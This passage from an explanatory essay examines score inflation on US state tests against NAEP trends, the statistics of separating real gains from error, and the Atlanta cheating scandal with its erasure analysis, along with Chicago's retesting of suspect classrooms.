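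Ho could use only 82 of the 200 possible comparisons across 50 states, two subjects and two grades. These came from 26 states, because the others had changed their tests or pass marks, did not test the right grade, or published too little information. On average, scores rose by 0.115 SD on the state test and 0.031 SD on NAEP, a difference of 0.084 SD. This means a randomly chosen 2005 student would outscore a randomly chosen 2003 student about 53 percent of the time on the state test and 51 percent of the time on NAEP. The state trend was more positive than the NAEP trend in 62 of the 82 cases. In 21 cases, scores rose on the state test but fell on NAEP, while the reverse happened in only four.

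The average gap was much smaller than the one in Texas in the 1990s, even allowing for the shorter period, but it was probably an underestimate. Random error in students' scores makes gains look smaller in SD units, and Ho could correct for this on NAEP but not on the state tests.

The results fit the idea that schools were concentrating on the content of state tests, but Ho cautioned that the state tests and NAEP differ, so their results need not match. Some states tested English language arts, which is broader than reading, and a few tested in the fall instead of the spring. However, two earlier studies, one of them by Ho, sorted state test questions into NAEP's content categories and could not fully explain the gaps by differences in content.

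Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, extended the analysis to 2007. From 2005 to 2007, the average gap was 0.040 SD, about half that of the previous two years, and the state trend was ahead in only 58 percent of cases. State trends have stayed ahead since then, and reardon and colleagues estimate the gap at about 0.05 SD per two-year period between 2009 and 2024.

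The follow-up also suggests caution about any single state's result. For 60 combinations of state, grade and subject, Thiessen and colleagues could measure the gap in both two-year periods. The correlation between the first gap and the second was −0.14, so a state test that was far ahead of NAEP in one period was no more likely than others to be far ahead in the next. This could mean that much of the variation between states was noise, or that scores in some places rose quickly and then leveled off. Either way, the average gap is much more reliable than a list of the states with the largest gaps.

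### Where real gains appeared

State test scores rose faster than NAEP scores in Kentucky, which was trying to build its test around higher standards, and in Texas, which relied mostly on multiple-choice questions. This happened in the 1990s, when only some states had attached serious consequences to their tests, and again under a federal law that covered every state. It therefore seems unlikely that one badly designed test or one state's curriculum caused the gap. But students were often making real progress at the same time, and some of it showed up in NAEP scores.

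The clearest example is fourth-grade mathematics. In Texas, the NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43 SD in four years are large by the standards of education research. For comparison, Klein and colleagues note that small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 SD. In Ho's study, fourth-grade mathematics was the only combination of grade and subject in which the state and NAEP trends did not differ significantly, and the only one in which the average NAEP trend was well above zero.

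The figures from Thiessen and colleagues follow the same pattern. The averages below combine two-year and four-year gains, so they are useful for comparing rows but do not give a rate of progress.

| | Average gain on state tests (SD) | Average gain on NAEP (SD) | Cases in which the state gain was larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 mathematics | 0.171 | 0.125 | 58% |
| Grade 8 mathematics | 0.138 | 0.068 | 69% |
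| Grade 4 reading | 0.108 | 0.048 | 66% |
| Grade 8 reading | 0.112 | −0.005 | 71% |

Nearly three quarters of the average state gain in fourth-grade mathematics also appeared on NAEP, but none of the gain in eighth-grade reading did. State officials who looked only at their own results would have seen healthy improvement in all four rows and couldn't have known that the eighth-grade reading gains were the ones to worry about. Some of the contrast between the subjects may come from states that tested English language arts, since NAEP tests only reading. That would not explain why eighth graders did worse than fourth graders on NAEP in both subjects.

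Kentucky's reading scores eventually rose on NAEP as well. The fourth-grade average went from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, according to an analysis by Lauress Wise, although the state excluded more students from the 1998 test. Education Week listed Kentucky as one of only five states with statistically significant gains in NAEP reading since 1992. Texas gained 5 points over the same six years, too few to rule out chance.

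## How much of a gap between two tests is inflation?

State tests have shown larger gains than NAEP in most of the places and periods researchers have checked, but inflation is only one possible reason. Random error can also produce a gap, as can differences in content, effort or the students tested. Some of these would make inflation look worse than it is, and others could hide it.

### Different content

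An audit overstates inflation if NAEP barely covers the topics in which students improved most, and understates it if NAEP gives those topics too much weight.

States differ in what they teach. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, compares four states' primary-school standards on data and probability. Arizona expected third graders to read pie charts divided into halves and quarters, and North Carolina expected them to solve problems with permutations and combinations. Neither topic appeared in the other three states' standards for those grades.

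If such mismatches were random, they would favor NAEP about as often as the state tests. Yet reardon and colleagues find that average scores rose more on state tests than on NAEP in all six two-year periods they studied between 2009 and 2024, by 0.01 to 0.09 SD. One would expect a consistent lead like this if schools concentrate on the material covered by their own state's tests. Whether that counts as inflation depends on the domain the scores are meant to represent, as in the dispute over state standards.

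### Effort and the students tested

Low student effort on NAEP lowers scores, but it affects their trend only if the size of the effect changes between rounds. Suppose low effort lowers scores by 0.20 SD in one round and 0.25 SD in the next. A state that really improves by 0.10 SD will then show a gain of only 0.05 SD, and the missing 0.05 SD will look like inflation on the state test.

That is about the size of the average two-year gap, so a drop in effort could explain one period. But the average gaps between 2009 and 2024 add up to nearly 0.3 SD, even counting the pandemic years, when state scores fell slightly more than NAEP scores. To explain them all, students' effort on NAEP would have had to keep falling, and by a lot, over those 15 years.

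Students might also have begun to try harder on the state test, which would widen the gap too. This would still count as inflation, because a score that rises through effort alone overstates what students have learned.

The most direct evidence on effort comes from a 1991 study by Koretz and his colleagues. As Phelps describes it, a school district had replaced one commercial achievement test with another in 1987. Three years later, the researchers gave the old test to 840 third graders in 36 schools. In mathematics, these students scored about half a school year below the district's results on the current test. Perhaps they made less effort because the old test no longer counted. To check this, the researchers gave other third graders a parallel form of the current test, with different questions of the same kind and again with nothing at stake. Their scores were about the same as the district's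 official results, or slightly higher.

Apparently these children tried about as hard when the test didn't count, which makes sense if the pressure was on their teachers rather than on them. But practice on the regular test may have raised scores on the parallel form and hidden a drop caused by lower effort. Teenagers may also behave differently from third graders.

A change in who takes the tests can raise or lower the gap. reardon and colleagues limit this problem by dropping cases where fewer than 95 percent of students took the state test. If participation fell from 100 to 95 percent, and the missing students would have scored 1 SD below the state average, the average for the rest would rise by about 0.05 SD. That would be enough to produce a typical two-year gap, but any further fall in participation would exclude the state from the data.

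Excluding students from NAEP doesn't seem to change the average gap much either. A May 2026 draft by reardon and colleagues used NAEP averages that included estimates for excluded students, and the gap since 2009 was 0.045 SD. In the August version, which used ordinary NAEP averages, the gap was 0.051 SD, though other details of the method had also changed.

### Sampling and equating error

NAEP has sampling error because only some students take it. If this year's sample happens to include stronger schools than the last one, NAEP will show a gain that never happened. Sampling error is as likely to hide inflation as to create the appearance of it.

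If NCES drew 1,750 students completely at random in each round, the typical error in a state's two-year change would be about 0.034 SD. But it draws them from only around 100 schools, and students at the same school tend to be similar. Partly for this reason, the typical error since 2015 has been 0.047 SD.

District samples are smaller, so their results are even less certain. According to Education Next's *Hard Lessons from the New NAEP Results*, Los Angeles gained nine points in eighth-grade reading in 2022, when the national average fell by three points and no state improved. Skeptics wondered whether something had gone wrong with the sample. An audit based on that one result could have missed a lot of inflation.

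NAEP also tests different children each time. Education Next's *What Can NAEP Tell Us About How Much U.S. Children Are Learning?* points out that the fourth graders of 2017 were not the same children as those of 2015. But an unusually strong class should do better on both tests, so this alone would not create a gap.

State tests have very little sampling error because nearly everyone takes them. Their main random error comes from equating, the statistical adjustment that puts scores from different test forms (sets of questions) on one scale. Developers usually repeat some old questions on the new form. If this year's students do better than last year's on the repeated questions, developers infer that students have improved. If they do equally well on those but badly on the new ones, developers infer that the new questions are harder.

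Equating two forms of a test introduces error that depends on which questions the developers happen to repeat, and testing more students does not remove it. Michaelides and Haertel (2014), which reardon and colleagues cite, studied a state test with 44 repeated questions. The results imply an error of about 0.04 SD each time the state equates two forms, or 0.06 SD over two years. This is more than the average gap between state tests and NAEP. Professional standards call for states to report equating error, but reardon and colleagues could not find it in any state's technical reports.

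Equating error can also overstate or understate the gain, as long as the repeated questions stay secret. If teachers recognized them and drilled students on them, the equating would exaggerate the gain.

### Is lax security the real cause?

Richard Phelps, who has worked in test development, rejects the theory that high stakes inflate scores. In *What Causes Test-score Inflation?*, he concludes that lax security is both necessary and sufficient for inflation, and that high stakes are neither. His main evidence comes from John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia physician who reported in 1987 that every state using nationally normed commercial tests claimed to be above the national average. With one exception, these tests carried no formal consequences. Schools typically bought them, gave them to their own students and reused the same questions for years.

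Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, also objects to audits. Phelps argues that scores are much less reliable on low-stakes tests than on high-stakes tests, mainly because students aren't interested in the low-stakes ones, so a trend in low-stakes scores can't be used to check anything.

Cannell's findings do show that scores can become inflated without formal rewards or penalties. But part of this disagreement is about what "stakes" means. In an interview with the education magazine Tes, Koretz counted informal pressure on teachers as stakes. Phelps thinks publicity is too weak to count, but he agrees that administrators wanted rising scores to boast about. Under either definition, schools have a reason to raise scores published under their own names, but NAEP publishes no school scores.

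Phelps's own analysis of Cannell's data gives little support to the security theory. Phelps measures inflation as how far a state stood above the national midpoint on commercial tests, after subtracting its advantage or disadvantage on NAEP. Inflation averaged 10.6 percentage points in states with lax security and 8.9 in states with tight security. In a regression on 20 states that also included stakes, the reuse of questions and general achievement, security had no significant effect (p = 0.61). High stakes were associated with less inflation, though not significantly at the 5 percent level. Phelps concedes that the regression is not a good test of the security theory, because states with several tests could choose which one's security to describe.

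A low NAEP score was the strongest predictor of inflation in the regression. Some of that relationship may come from the calculation itself, since Phelps calculated inflation by subtracting a state's standing on NAEP. The calculation also relies on NAEP as a trustworthy benchmark for other tests, as auditors do.

The best evidence against the security theory comes from the parallel form in the 1991 study, which had different questions from the regular test, so memorized answers would not have helped. Students did just as well on it as on the regular test, but much worse on a different test of the same subject. This is what we would expect if teachers had prepared them for one kind of test rather than for particular leaked questions. The later gains in Texas are also hard to blame on reused questions, because the state wrote new ones every year.

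In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a hostile review of one of Koretz's books, Phelps replies that tests based on state standards cover the whole domain because developers write at least one question for every standard. New York's eighth-grade test is a clear exception, since it covered only 58 percent of the state's standards in three years. Koretz and Béguin point out that most standards can be tested in many ways, so much of the domain may remain untested even when every standard has a question.

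Phelps also argues that coaching hardly works. A review of 21 comparisons found that it raised scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, by 0.09 SD in verbal and 0.16 SD in mathematics, which Phelps calls "virtually nothing." But state tests have outgained NAEP by only about 0.05 SD every two years, so coaching effects of that size could matter a lot in an audit.

If NAEP scores had become inflated in the way Cannell's test scores did, audits would have understated the inflation on state tests. Phelps acknowledges that outside staff run NAEP under tight security, so by Phelps's own standard its scores should be free of inflation. Students' lack of interest remains a concern, but it would have to grow over time to distort the trend. Security still matters, since leaked answers can also widen a gap.

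### Separating real changes from error

Earlier studies averaged the gaps between state tests and NAEP but did not estimate how much of the variation between states was error. The model in *Two Watches* estimates this for two-year changes in reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8. It leaves out 2019 to 2022, a three-year period with unusually large changes.

For a given state, subject and grade, let A be the true change on NAEP and T the true change on the state test, both in SD units. Researchers see each of them with some error:

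observed NAEP change = A + e_A

observed state change = T + e_T

The model assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to each other and to the true changes, so they tend to cancel out over many comparisons, and the average gap is the average of T minus the average of A. Reardon and colleagues estimate this gap at 0.051 SD per two-year period since 2009 (628 comparisons) and 0.047 SD since 2015 (327 comparisons). If the later comparisons were independent, the uncertainty in their average would be only about 0.01 SD either way, too small for chance to explain a gap of 0.047 SD.

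More than half of the variation between states in two-year NAEP trends is sampling error. Since 2015, states' observed changes on NAEP have had a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of about 0.0039. Sampling error accounts for about 0.0022 of this, which leaves 0.0016 for true differences. The reliability, meaning the true share of the variance, is about 0.43, or 0.45 if calculated for each state and then averaged. Since 2009 it has been 0.48.

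The model can then estimate how closely the true changes on the two tests are related. Because the errors are unrelated, they don't affect the covariance, which measures how far the changes rise and fall together. The correlation between the true changes since 2015 is:

r = Cov(A, T) / √(Var(A) × Var(T)) = 0.00210 / √(0.00164 × 0.00789) ≈ 0.58

The same calculation gives 0.45 for the whole period since 2009. But it treats state trends as almost free of error, so it doesn't account for error from equating.

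The researchers estimated the missing error from how much state test gains varied between grades in the same state and subject. That variance was about 0.0042. NAEP results suggest that true differences between grades account for only 0.0004 to 0.0011 of it, so around 0.003 to 0.004 must be error, probably nearly all from equating. This is close to the figure implied by Michaelides and Haertel. Removing this error from the variance of the state changes raises the correlation since 2015 to between 0.74 and 0.83 and lowers the reliability of state trends to between 0.49 and 0.61, not much higher than NAEP's.

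These estimates are still changing. The May draft gave a correlation of 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015, before any adjustment for equating error, and put NAEP's reliability at 0.49 and 0.38. The average gap has hardly changed between drafts.

### Why the whole gap is not called inflation

reardon and colleagues treat the gap of 0.05 SD as a description of how the two tests differ, not as a measurement of inflation. It could come from narrow test preparation, but schools might also be making real progress on state standards that NAEP doesn't fully cover.

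The correlation does not show how much of the gap is inflation. If scores in every state were inflated by 0.05 SD, the true changes on the two tests could still have a correlation of 1. A correlation below 1 shows that the tests differ by more than a uniform gap, for example because their content differs or because inflation varies from state to state.

The results by subject suggest that differences in content between the tests play some part. Before adjusting for equating error, the correlation since 2015 was only 0.35 in eighth-grade reading, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 in the other three combinations of grade and subject. One reason may be that many states test English language arts instead of reading alone. The average gap was also larger in reading (about 0.06 SD in both grades) than in mathematics (0.026 SD in fourth grade and 0.041 SD in eighth). But fourth-grade reading had the largest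 gap and a correlation as high as in mathematics, so differences in content are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Falling effort and changes in the students tested seem too small to explain a gap that has lasted this long, and random error would not keep favoring the state tests. This leaves inflation and legitimate differences in content, which are hard to separate because reallocation shifts teaching toward the content the state tests cover. Inflation could be less than 0.05 SD per period if the untested topics don't matter much, or more if some preparation for state tests also raises NAEP scores.

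### One state's two-year gain

Suppose a state gains 0.10 SD on its own test in two years and a fifth as much, 0.02 SD, on NAEP. With a typical error of 0.047 SD, the 95 percent range for the true NAEP change runs from −0.07 to 0.11 SD, so students might have lost ground or gained as much as the state test shows.

The gap of 0.08 SD is even less certain, since it contains the errors of both tests. The estimates above give it a range of about −0.07 to 0.23 SD. On this evidence alone, an auditor could not rule out that the true gain on the state test was smaller than the gain on NAEP.

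Combining the two tests gives a better estimate of the true NAEP change. The method starts from the average change on NAEP since 2015, which was −0.018 SD, and adjusts it according to how far the state's results differ from the average on each test. The average change on state tests was 0.029 SD. The variances in the model imply a weight of about 0.33 for the NAEP result and 0.18 for the state result:

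−0.018 + 0.33 × (0.02 + 0.018) + 0.18 × (0.10 − 0.029) ≈ 0.007

The table compares this with other ways to estimate the same change. The typical errors are from reardon and colleagues.

| Basis of the estimate | True NAEP change (SD) | Typical error (SD) | 95% range (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAEP alone | 0.02 | 0.047 | −0.07 to 0.11 |
| State test, minus the average gap | 0.05 | 0.074 | −0.09 to 0.20 |
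| State test, adjusted toward the average | 0.00 | 0.033 | −0.06 to 0.07 |
| Both tests combined | 0.01 | 0.027 | −0.05 to 0.06 |

The combined range is about 40 percent narrower than the range for NAEP alone. The adjusted state result is also more accurate than NAEP's own measurement, because true NAEP changes don't vary much between states. Guessing the average change for every state, without using either test, would give a typical error of only about 0.040 SD.

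This precision depends on a stable relationship between the tests. The researchers tested this by predicting NAEP changes in one period from state results, with a model fitted to other periods. The typical error was 0.030 SD for 2022 to 2024, but 0.057 SD for 2017 to 2019.

An auditor should also be careful about how they use the combined estimate, because it depends partly on the test being audited. If cheating added 0.10 SD to this state's result on that test, the combined estimate of its NAEP change would rise by almost 0.02 SD.

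The noise in single comparisons helps explain why Thiessen, Magda and Ho found that a state's gap in one period did not predict its gap in the next. The estimates since 2015 imply that only about a fifth to a third of the variation in observed gaps is real. Consecutive periods also share a year, so if NAEP happened to draw a low-scoring sample in 2005, the gap for 2003–05 would look too wide and the gap for 2005–07 too narrow.

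Auditors can learn more about one state by waiting. A gap that grew by 0.05 SD every two years would reach 0.20 SD after eight years. NAEP's sampling error would stay about the same, because only the first and last samples affect the total change. But the state would have equated its test eight times, and if the equating errors were independent, they would add up to a typical error of 0.11 to 0.13 SD.

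## What did NAEP show in Atlanta, and what caught the cheating?

In the 2000s, scores in Atlanta's public schools rose on Georgia's high-stakes test, and the district's NAEP scores rose faster than the nation's. But educators in dozens of schools were changing students' answers on the state test or giving students the answers. Newspaper reporting, an analysis of erasure marks and about 2,100 interviews exposed the cheating. The NAEP results had given no reason to suspect it, and the district's superintendent later cited them in her defense.

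### Targets under Beverly Hall

Beverly Hall became superintendent in 1999. Each year her administration set targets for every school and grade, based mainly on the previous year's results on the state's Criterion-Referenced Competency Test (CRCT). The CRCT was a multiple-choice test for grades 1 to 8 that rated students as not meeting, meeting or exceeding the state's standards. A typical target might require a school to raise the share of students exceeding the mathematics standard by 3 percentage points and cut the share not meeting it by 2. Weaker schools had to improve more.

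*Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, by the governor's special investigators Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, describes the rewards and penalties tied to these targets. If a school met 70 percent of its targets, every employee from the bus drivers to the principal received a bonus of $50 to $2,000. Staff from these schools sat on the floor of the Georgia Dome at the district's annual celebration, and everyone else sat in the upper stands. Hall told principals that she would replace them if they missed their targets for three years, and 90 percent of principals were replaced during her tenure. One principal made a teacher crawl under a table at a staff meeting because her students' scores were low.

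The investigators concluded that the bonuses gave people little reason to cheat, and that fear of dismissal and public ridicule mattered much more. Cheating also made later targets harder to reach. Suppose that 60 percent of a school's fourth graders can meet the standard, but the staff change enough answers to report 70 percent. The next target might be 73 percent. Even if the school's true rate then rises by 3 points, it will fall 10 points short unless the staff cheat again.

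At Parks Middle School, the cheating began in 2006, in a new principal's first year. According to Wilson and colleagues, a teacher opened the plastic wrapping around the test booklets with a razor blade, copied the tests and melted the wrapping closed with a lighter. Other teachers used the copies to give students the answers. After the test, a small group changed wrong answers on the students' sheets. The school's testing coordinator would not have allowed this, so the principal got the coordinator out of the building, once by hosting a retirement lunch.

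The share of Parks eighth graders who met the state's mathematics standard rose from 24 to 86 percent in a single year. If scores followed a bell curve and the spread and pass mark stayed the same, this was a gain of about 1.8 SD. The average state in Ho's study gained 0.115 SD on its own test in two years. Atlanta's leaders publicly praised the school.

### The first suspicious gains

In late 2008, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported suspicious one-year gains at a few elementary schools. The newspaper then examined testing across the district, which led to a state inquiry, according to *Atlanta Cheating Scandal Reverberates* (Maxwell, 2013).

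In one of the early cases, fifth graders from five schools who had failed the state mathematics test in spring 2008 attended summer classes at Deerwood Academy and took the test again. Judd (2009), in *Cheating signals schools' pressure*, reported that state investigators suspected someone had diverted one group's answer sheets before grading. The Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Comprehensive Audit Report* (2009) lists an average gain of 41.2 points for Deerwood's students, compared with 16.4 points statewide. Deerwood's gain was 3.5 standard deviations above the state average. If schools' gains followed a bell curve, about one school in 4,300 would have a gain that large by chance.

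This kind of check compares each school's gain with other schools' gains on the same test, so it needs no second test. But excellent summer teaching could also produce an unusual gain, and a school that cheats by about the same amount every year won't show an unusual gain at all. The state therefore looked for physical evidence on the answer sheets.

### How erasure analysis works

When a student changes an answer on a paper test, the scanner that grades it can detect the faint mark left behind. Software can count how many answers changed from wrong to right. If someone corrects a stack of answer sheets, the class will have far more of these changes than usual.

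In February 2010, Georgia published an analysis of the spring 2009 test for every public elementary and middle school in the state. Its testing contractor, CTB/McGraw-Hill, calculated the average number of wrong-to-right erasures in each class and compared it with the state average for the same grade and subject. Each comparison drew on about 125,000 students. The contractor flagged any class that was at least three standard deviations above the state average.

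The SD in this rule is the one for class averages, which vary less than individual students do. The contractor divided the SD for students by the square root of the class size, as Sass, Apperson and Bueno (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes*, explain. Suppose students across the state average 2 wrong-to-right erasures, with an SD of 2. For a class of 25, the relevant SD is:

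2 / √25 = 0.4

The state would flag the class if its average reached 3.2 erasures (2 + 3 × 0.4). If a teacher changed six answers on every sheet, the average would be about 8, which is 15 SDs above normal. If the teacher changed six answers on only five sheets, the average would be about 3.2, just enough to flag the class.

Wilson and colleagues put the odds of a class reaching three SDs by chance at one in 370. That figure includes classes with unusually few erasures, so the odds of a class having unusually many are about one in 740. Both figures assume that students in a class erase independently. But a teacher who urges everyone to check their work could raise the count for the whole class, as could students who fill in the wrong column and correct it.

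A single flagged class is therefore weak evidence, and the state sorted schools by the share of their classes it had flagged. *GOSA's releases 2009 Spring CRCT Analysis Results* (2010), from the Governor's Office of Student Achievement, placed 4 percent of Georgia's schools under "severe concern," meaning at least a quarter of their classes were flagged. In Atlanta, 51 percent of schools were in that category. At Parks, the state flagged 89.5 percent of classes, the highest share in Georgia. Many classes in the city had counts 20 to 50 SDs above the state average, which careful checking by students could hardly explain.

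Erasure analysis can't detect answers that a teacher gave students before or during the test. Sass and colleagues looked for this kind of cheating by estimating how many correct answers students had before any erasures. At schools with many flagged classes in both 2009 and 2010, that number fell sharply in grades 1 and 2 once the state watched the test more closely, but changed little in higher grades. Teachers read the questions aloud in those two grades, and some had used their tone of voice to signal the right answer.

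### The investigation and the trials

The special investigators, whom Governor Sonny Perdue appointed in August 2010, first checked the erasure data. They had the contractor rescan some of the answer sheets and examined thousands by hand. They found more erasures than the scanner had, because it ignored lighter marks. They then used the results to decide whom to interview, and reviewed more than 800,000 documents.

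In June 2011, investigators reported cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they had examined. They named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and 82 of the 178 had confessed. They traced organized misconduct back as far as 2001 and concluded that Hall knew or should have known about it. Hall denied knowing.

The confessions matter because the erasure counts could not show who had changed the answers. The investigators did not name anyone at several schools where the state had flagged many classes. At Harper Archer Middle School, for example, the state had flagged about a quarter of classes, but the investigators did not find enough evidence against any individual.

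A grand jury indicted Hall and 34 others in 2013. Hall died of breast cancer on March 2, 2015, without standing trial. Twelve defendants who had not accepted plea deals went to trial, and on April 1 a jury convicted 11 of them of racketeering, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Two of the 11 went to prison in 2018 after the US Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal.

The case ended when the last five defendants reached an agreement with prosecutors. They apologized to the children of Atlanta and gave up their remaining appeals, and in return they avoided prison. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal* reports that the agreement also required fines and thousands of hours of community service.

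### What changed in 2010

By the time students took the 2010 test, the erasure results were public and the state had sent monitors to the schools of most concern. The share of classes flagged fell from 89.5 to 4 percent at Parks, from 88.4 to 25 percent at Gideons Elementary, and from 83.3 to 7.1 percent at F. L. Stanton Elementary.

Some principals suggested that news coverage had made students afraid to erase. This may explain some of the decline, but events at two other schools count against it. In 2009, the state flagged 40.7 percent of classes at Cook Elementary, where the investigators found that the principal had coordinated cheating. The district then moved that principal to BEST Academy, which had no monitors in 2010 because only 3.9 percent of its classes had been flagged. The share of flagged classes rose to 19.4 percent at BEST and fell to 5 percent at Cook, which had monitors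 and a new principal, even though students at both schools would have seen the same news coverage. The comparison can't separate the effect of the monitors from that of the change of principal.

Scores fell along with the erasures. Sass and colleagues report that students in flagged classes in 2009 scored about 0.5 SD higher than students in the investigated schools did in 2010, and about 0.5 SD higher than students in unflagged classes at the same schools in 2009. For comparison, Reardon and colleagues put the average two-year gap between state tests and NAEP at about 0.05 SD.

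### Atlanta's NAEP scores

Atlanta's NAEP results improved over the same years. The scores in the table come from *A Preliminary Analysis of Atlanta's Performance on the National Assessment* (Stedman, 2011). Gains are in standard deviations, based on a national standard deviation of roughly 28 points in fourth-grade mathematics and 36 points in the other three cases.

| | Atlanta in 2003 | Atlanta in 2009 | Atlanta's gain (SD) | National gain (SD) | Atlanta's gain minus 40% (SD) |
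|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 mathematics | 216 | 225 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Grade 8 mathematics | 244 | 259 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Grade 4 reading | 197 | 209 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Grade 8 reading | 240 | 250 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The last column allows for a possible change in the mix of students, discussed below. District results have more sampling error than state results, but error alone is unlikely to produce gains this large in both subjects and both grades.

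Federal officials checked whether anyone had tampered with the 2009 NAEP tests in Atlanta. Maxwell reports that they found no evidence of cheating and that school staff never handle the tests. The officials also compared the students sampled at 79 schools with those schools' enrollment records. At nine schools the sample did not quite match the records, but officials found plausible explanations, such as a school that had moved to a new neighborhood. Atlanta had excluded relatively few students with disabilities or limited English, so exclusions probably did not inflate the results. Jack Buckley, who ran NCES at the time, believed that the city's progress was real.

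Another reason to trust the NAEP results is that they did not fall when the cheating stopped. Marshall Smith, a former US undersecretary of education, gives Atlanta's gains from 2003 to 2011 in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Compared with Stedman's figures, they imply that the city gained another 7 points in eighth-grade mathematics between 2009 and 2011, and about 3 points each in fourth-grade mathematics, fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade reading. The changes in reading over those two years were not statistically significant, according to Education Week. But if falsified answers had raised Atlanta's NAEP scores before 2010, those scores would probably have fallen afterward, as the state test scores did.

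### How much of the progress was real?

Smith considers Atlanta's NAEP gains extraordinary. From 2003 to 2011, the city's scores in fourth-grade reading, eighth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics rose more than those of any state or any of the nine other urban districts with results for the whole period. In fourth-grade mathematics, two of the nine districts gained at least as much. Aldeman, in *Campbell's Law, Cheating, and Atlanta's NAEP Score Gains*, also argues that students made dramatic progress. Neither Smith nor Aldeman excuses the cheating, but Aldeman objects to treating the scandal as proof that schools should never use data to make decisions.

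Stedman calls the same progress limited, partly because gains of 9 to 15 points are small on a 500-point scale. But hardly anyone scores near either end of the scale, so its full length is a poor standard for judging gains. In 2009, the average eighth grader nationally scored only 43 points higher in mathematics than the average fourth grader. A gain of 15 points is about a third of that four-grade difference, or more than a year of schooling.

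Stedman is more convincing about how far the city still had to go. In 2009, only 11 percent of Atlanta's eighth graders were proficient in mathematics on NAEP, and 54 percent did not reach even the Basic level. Stedman estimates that at the current rate it would take 50 to 110 years to make every student proficient. The exact numbers mean little, since pass rates rarely rise in a straight line, but they show that a district can improve quickly and still have very low scores. Much of the disagreement with Smith comes from the difference between the size of the gain and the level reached.

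The two also disagree about what the largest gains mean. From 2002 to 2009, Atlanta's eighth-grade reading score rose 14 points, while the other districts in Stedman's comparison gained an average of 2.3. Smith would see an unusually successful district. Stedman suspects that teachers drilled students for tests, perhaps with questions that NAEP had published, but offers no direct evidence that this happened in Atlanta. Stedman also finds it odd that 11 of the 15 points gained in eighth-grade mathematics came between 2005 and 2007. The score rose another 3 points in the next round, which makes a lucky sample in 2007 a less likely explanation, because a score raised by luck would be expected to fall back.

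The journalist Dana Goldstein, whom Kevin Drum quotes in a Mother Jones blog post, raised a different concern, that the mix of students taking NAEP in Atlanta had changed. The number of white students doubled between 2002 and 2009, and the number of Hispanic students also rose. Both groups tended to score higher than the city's Black students. Mark Musick, a former chairman of NAEP's governing board, estimated that this change could account for as much as 40 percent of Atlanta's gains.

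For example, if the share of white students rises from 6 to 12 percent, and they score 50 points higher than everyone else, the district average will rise by 3 points even when no group has improved. The last column of the table shows Atlanta's gains, each reduced by 40 percent. The reduced gains are still larger than the national gains, but only barely in fourth-grade mathematics.

Drum replied by looking at Black students separately. Their eighth-grade mathematics score rose 21 points during Hall's tenure, from 241 to 262, and their reading score rose 16 points, from 233 to 249. Atlanta's eighth graders as a whole gained 22 points in mathematics from 2003 to 2011 and 17 in reading from 2002 to 2011. If the changing racial mix had produced 40 percent of the overall gain, one would expect Black students to have gained only about 13 points in mathematics. The mix therefore seems to have mattered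 little for eighth graders, although the incomes of Black students' families might also have changed. Drum did not check fourth graders, so Goldstein's concern could still apply to them.

Overall, the evidence favors Smith and Aldeman's view that students improved. It doesn't show that Hall's policies caused the improvement, and it can't confirm the results of any particular school.

### Why NAEP could not clear the schools

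Hall argued in *Education Week* that Atlanta's NAEP gains lent credence to the dramatic increases on the state test, according to *Former APS head Beverly Hall says national test proves real gains* (Mariano, 2011). But NAEP gains don't rule out cheating on the state test, because real learning in some schools can raise a district's average while staff in other schools falsify answers.

Suppose a district has 90 schools of equal size. In 60 of them, students improve by 0.5 SD. In the other 30, students don't improve, but staff change enough answers to raise the state test score by 0.5 SD. The state test will show a 0.5 SD gain in every school. If NAEP measures the real gains accurately, the district's NAEP average will rise by 0.33 SD. Two thirds of the state test gain would therefore appear on NAEP, compared with about a quarter in the average case in Ho's study. An auditor might well conclude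 that this district's scores were unusually trustworthy, even though a third of its schools were cheating.

NAEP cannot show which schools are responsible, since it publishes no school scores. Cheating at a single school might not noticeably affect the comparison either. If a school with 2 percent of the district's fourth graders falsified a gain of 1 SD, the district's average on the state test would rise by 0.02 SD. That is smaller than the typical error in a district's two-year change on NAEP, which would be about 0.05 SD even with a perfectly random sample of 875 students each time.

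Atlanta's cheating was widespread enough to have a larger effect. About 9,000 students with 2009 mathematics results were in flagged classes at the schools under investigation. The district had about 48,000 students, so roughly 30,000 would have been in grades 1 to 8 if students were spread evenly across grades. If the scores in flagged classes were 0.5 SD too high, the cheating raised the district's average by about 0.15 SD.

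An audit might have missed even that, because it compares changes in scores. If cheating raised the state average by 0.15 SD in both 2003 and 2009, it would have added nothing to the gain between those years, and the two tests could have shown identical trends while state scores were too high throughout. The investigators found misconduct as early as 2001, a year before NAEP first tested Atlanta as a separate district. To detect a steady amount of cheating, an auditor would need to compare score levels on the two tests, which is difficult when their content and pass marks differ, or wait for the cheating to stop.

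### Retesting suspect classrooms in Chicago

In two 2003 papers, Brian Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt described a more direct way to check individual classrooms in Chicago. They looked for suspicious answers, such as an unlikely string of identical responses from several students in a class, and for students whose scores jumped one year and then rose very little, or fell, the next.

Chicago's school officials then retested some classrooms under supervision, including classrooms that Jacob and Levitt suspected of cheating and others for comparison. Scores fell sharply in the suspect classrooms but held up in the comparison classrooms, including some with large gains and no suspicious answers. The comparison matters because students might do worse on any second test if they are tired or don't care about the result. It also helped clear teachers whose students had made large gains honestly.

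A supervised retest is an audit test in a narrow sense. It can show whether students in one room can earn their reported scores without help, which NAEP can't do. But it would not detect ordinary coaching if the retest resembled the original test.

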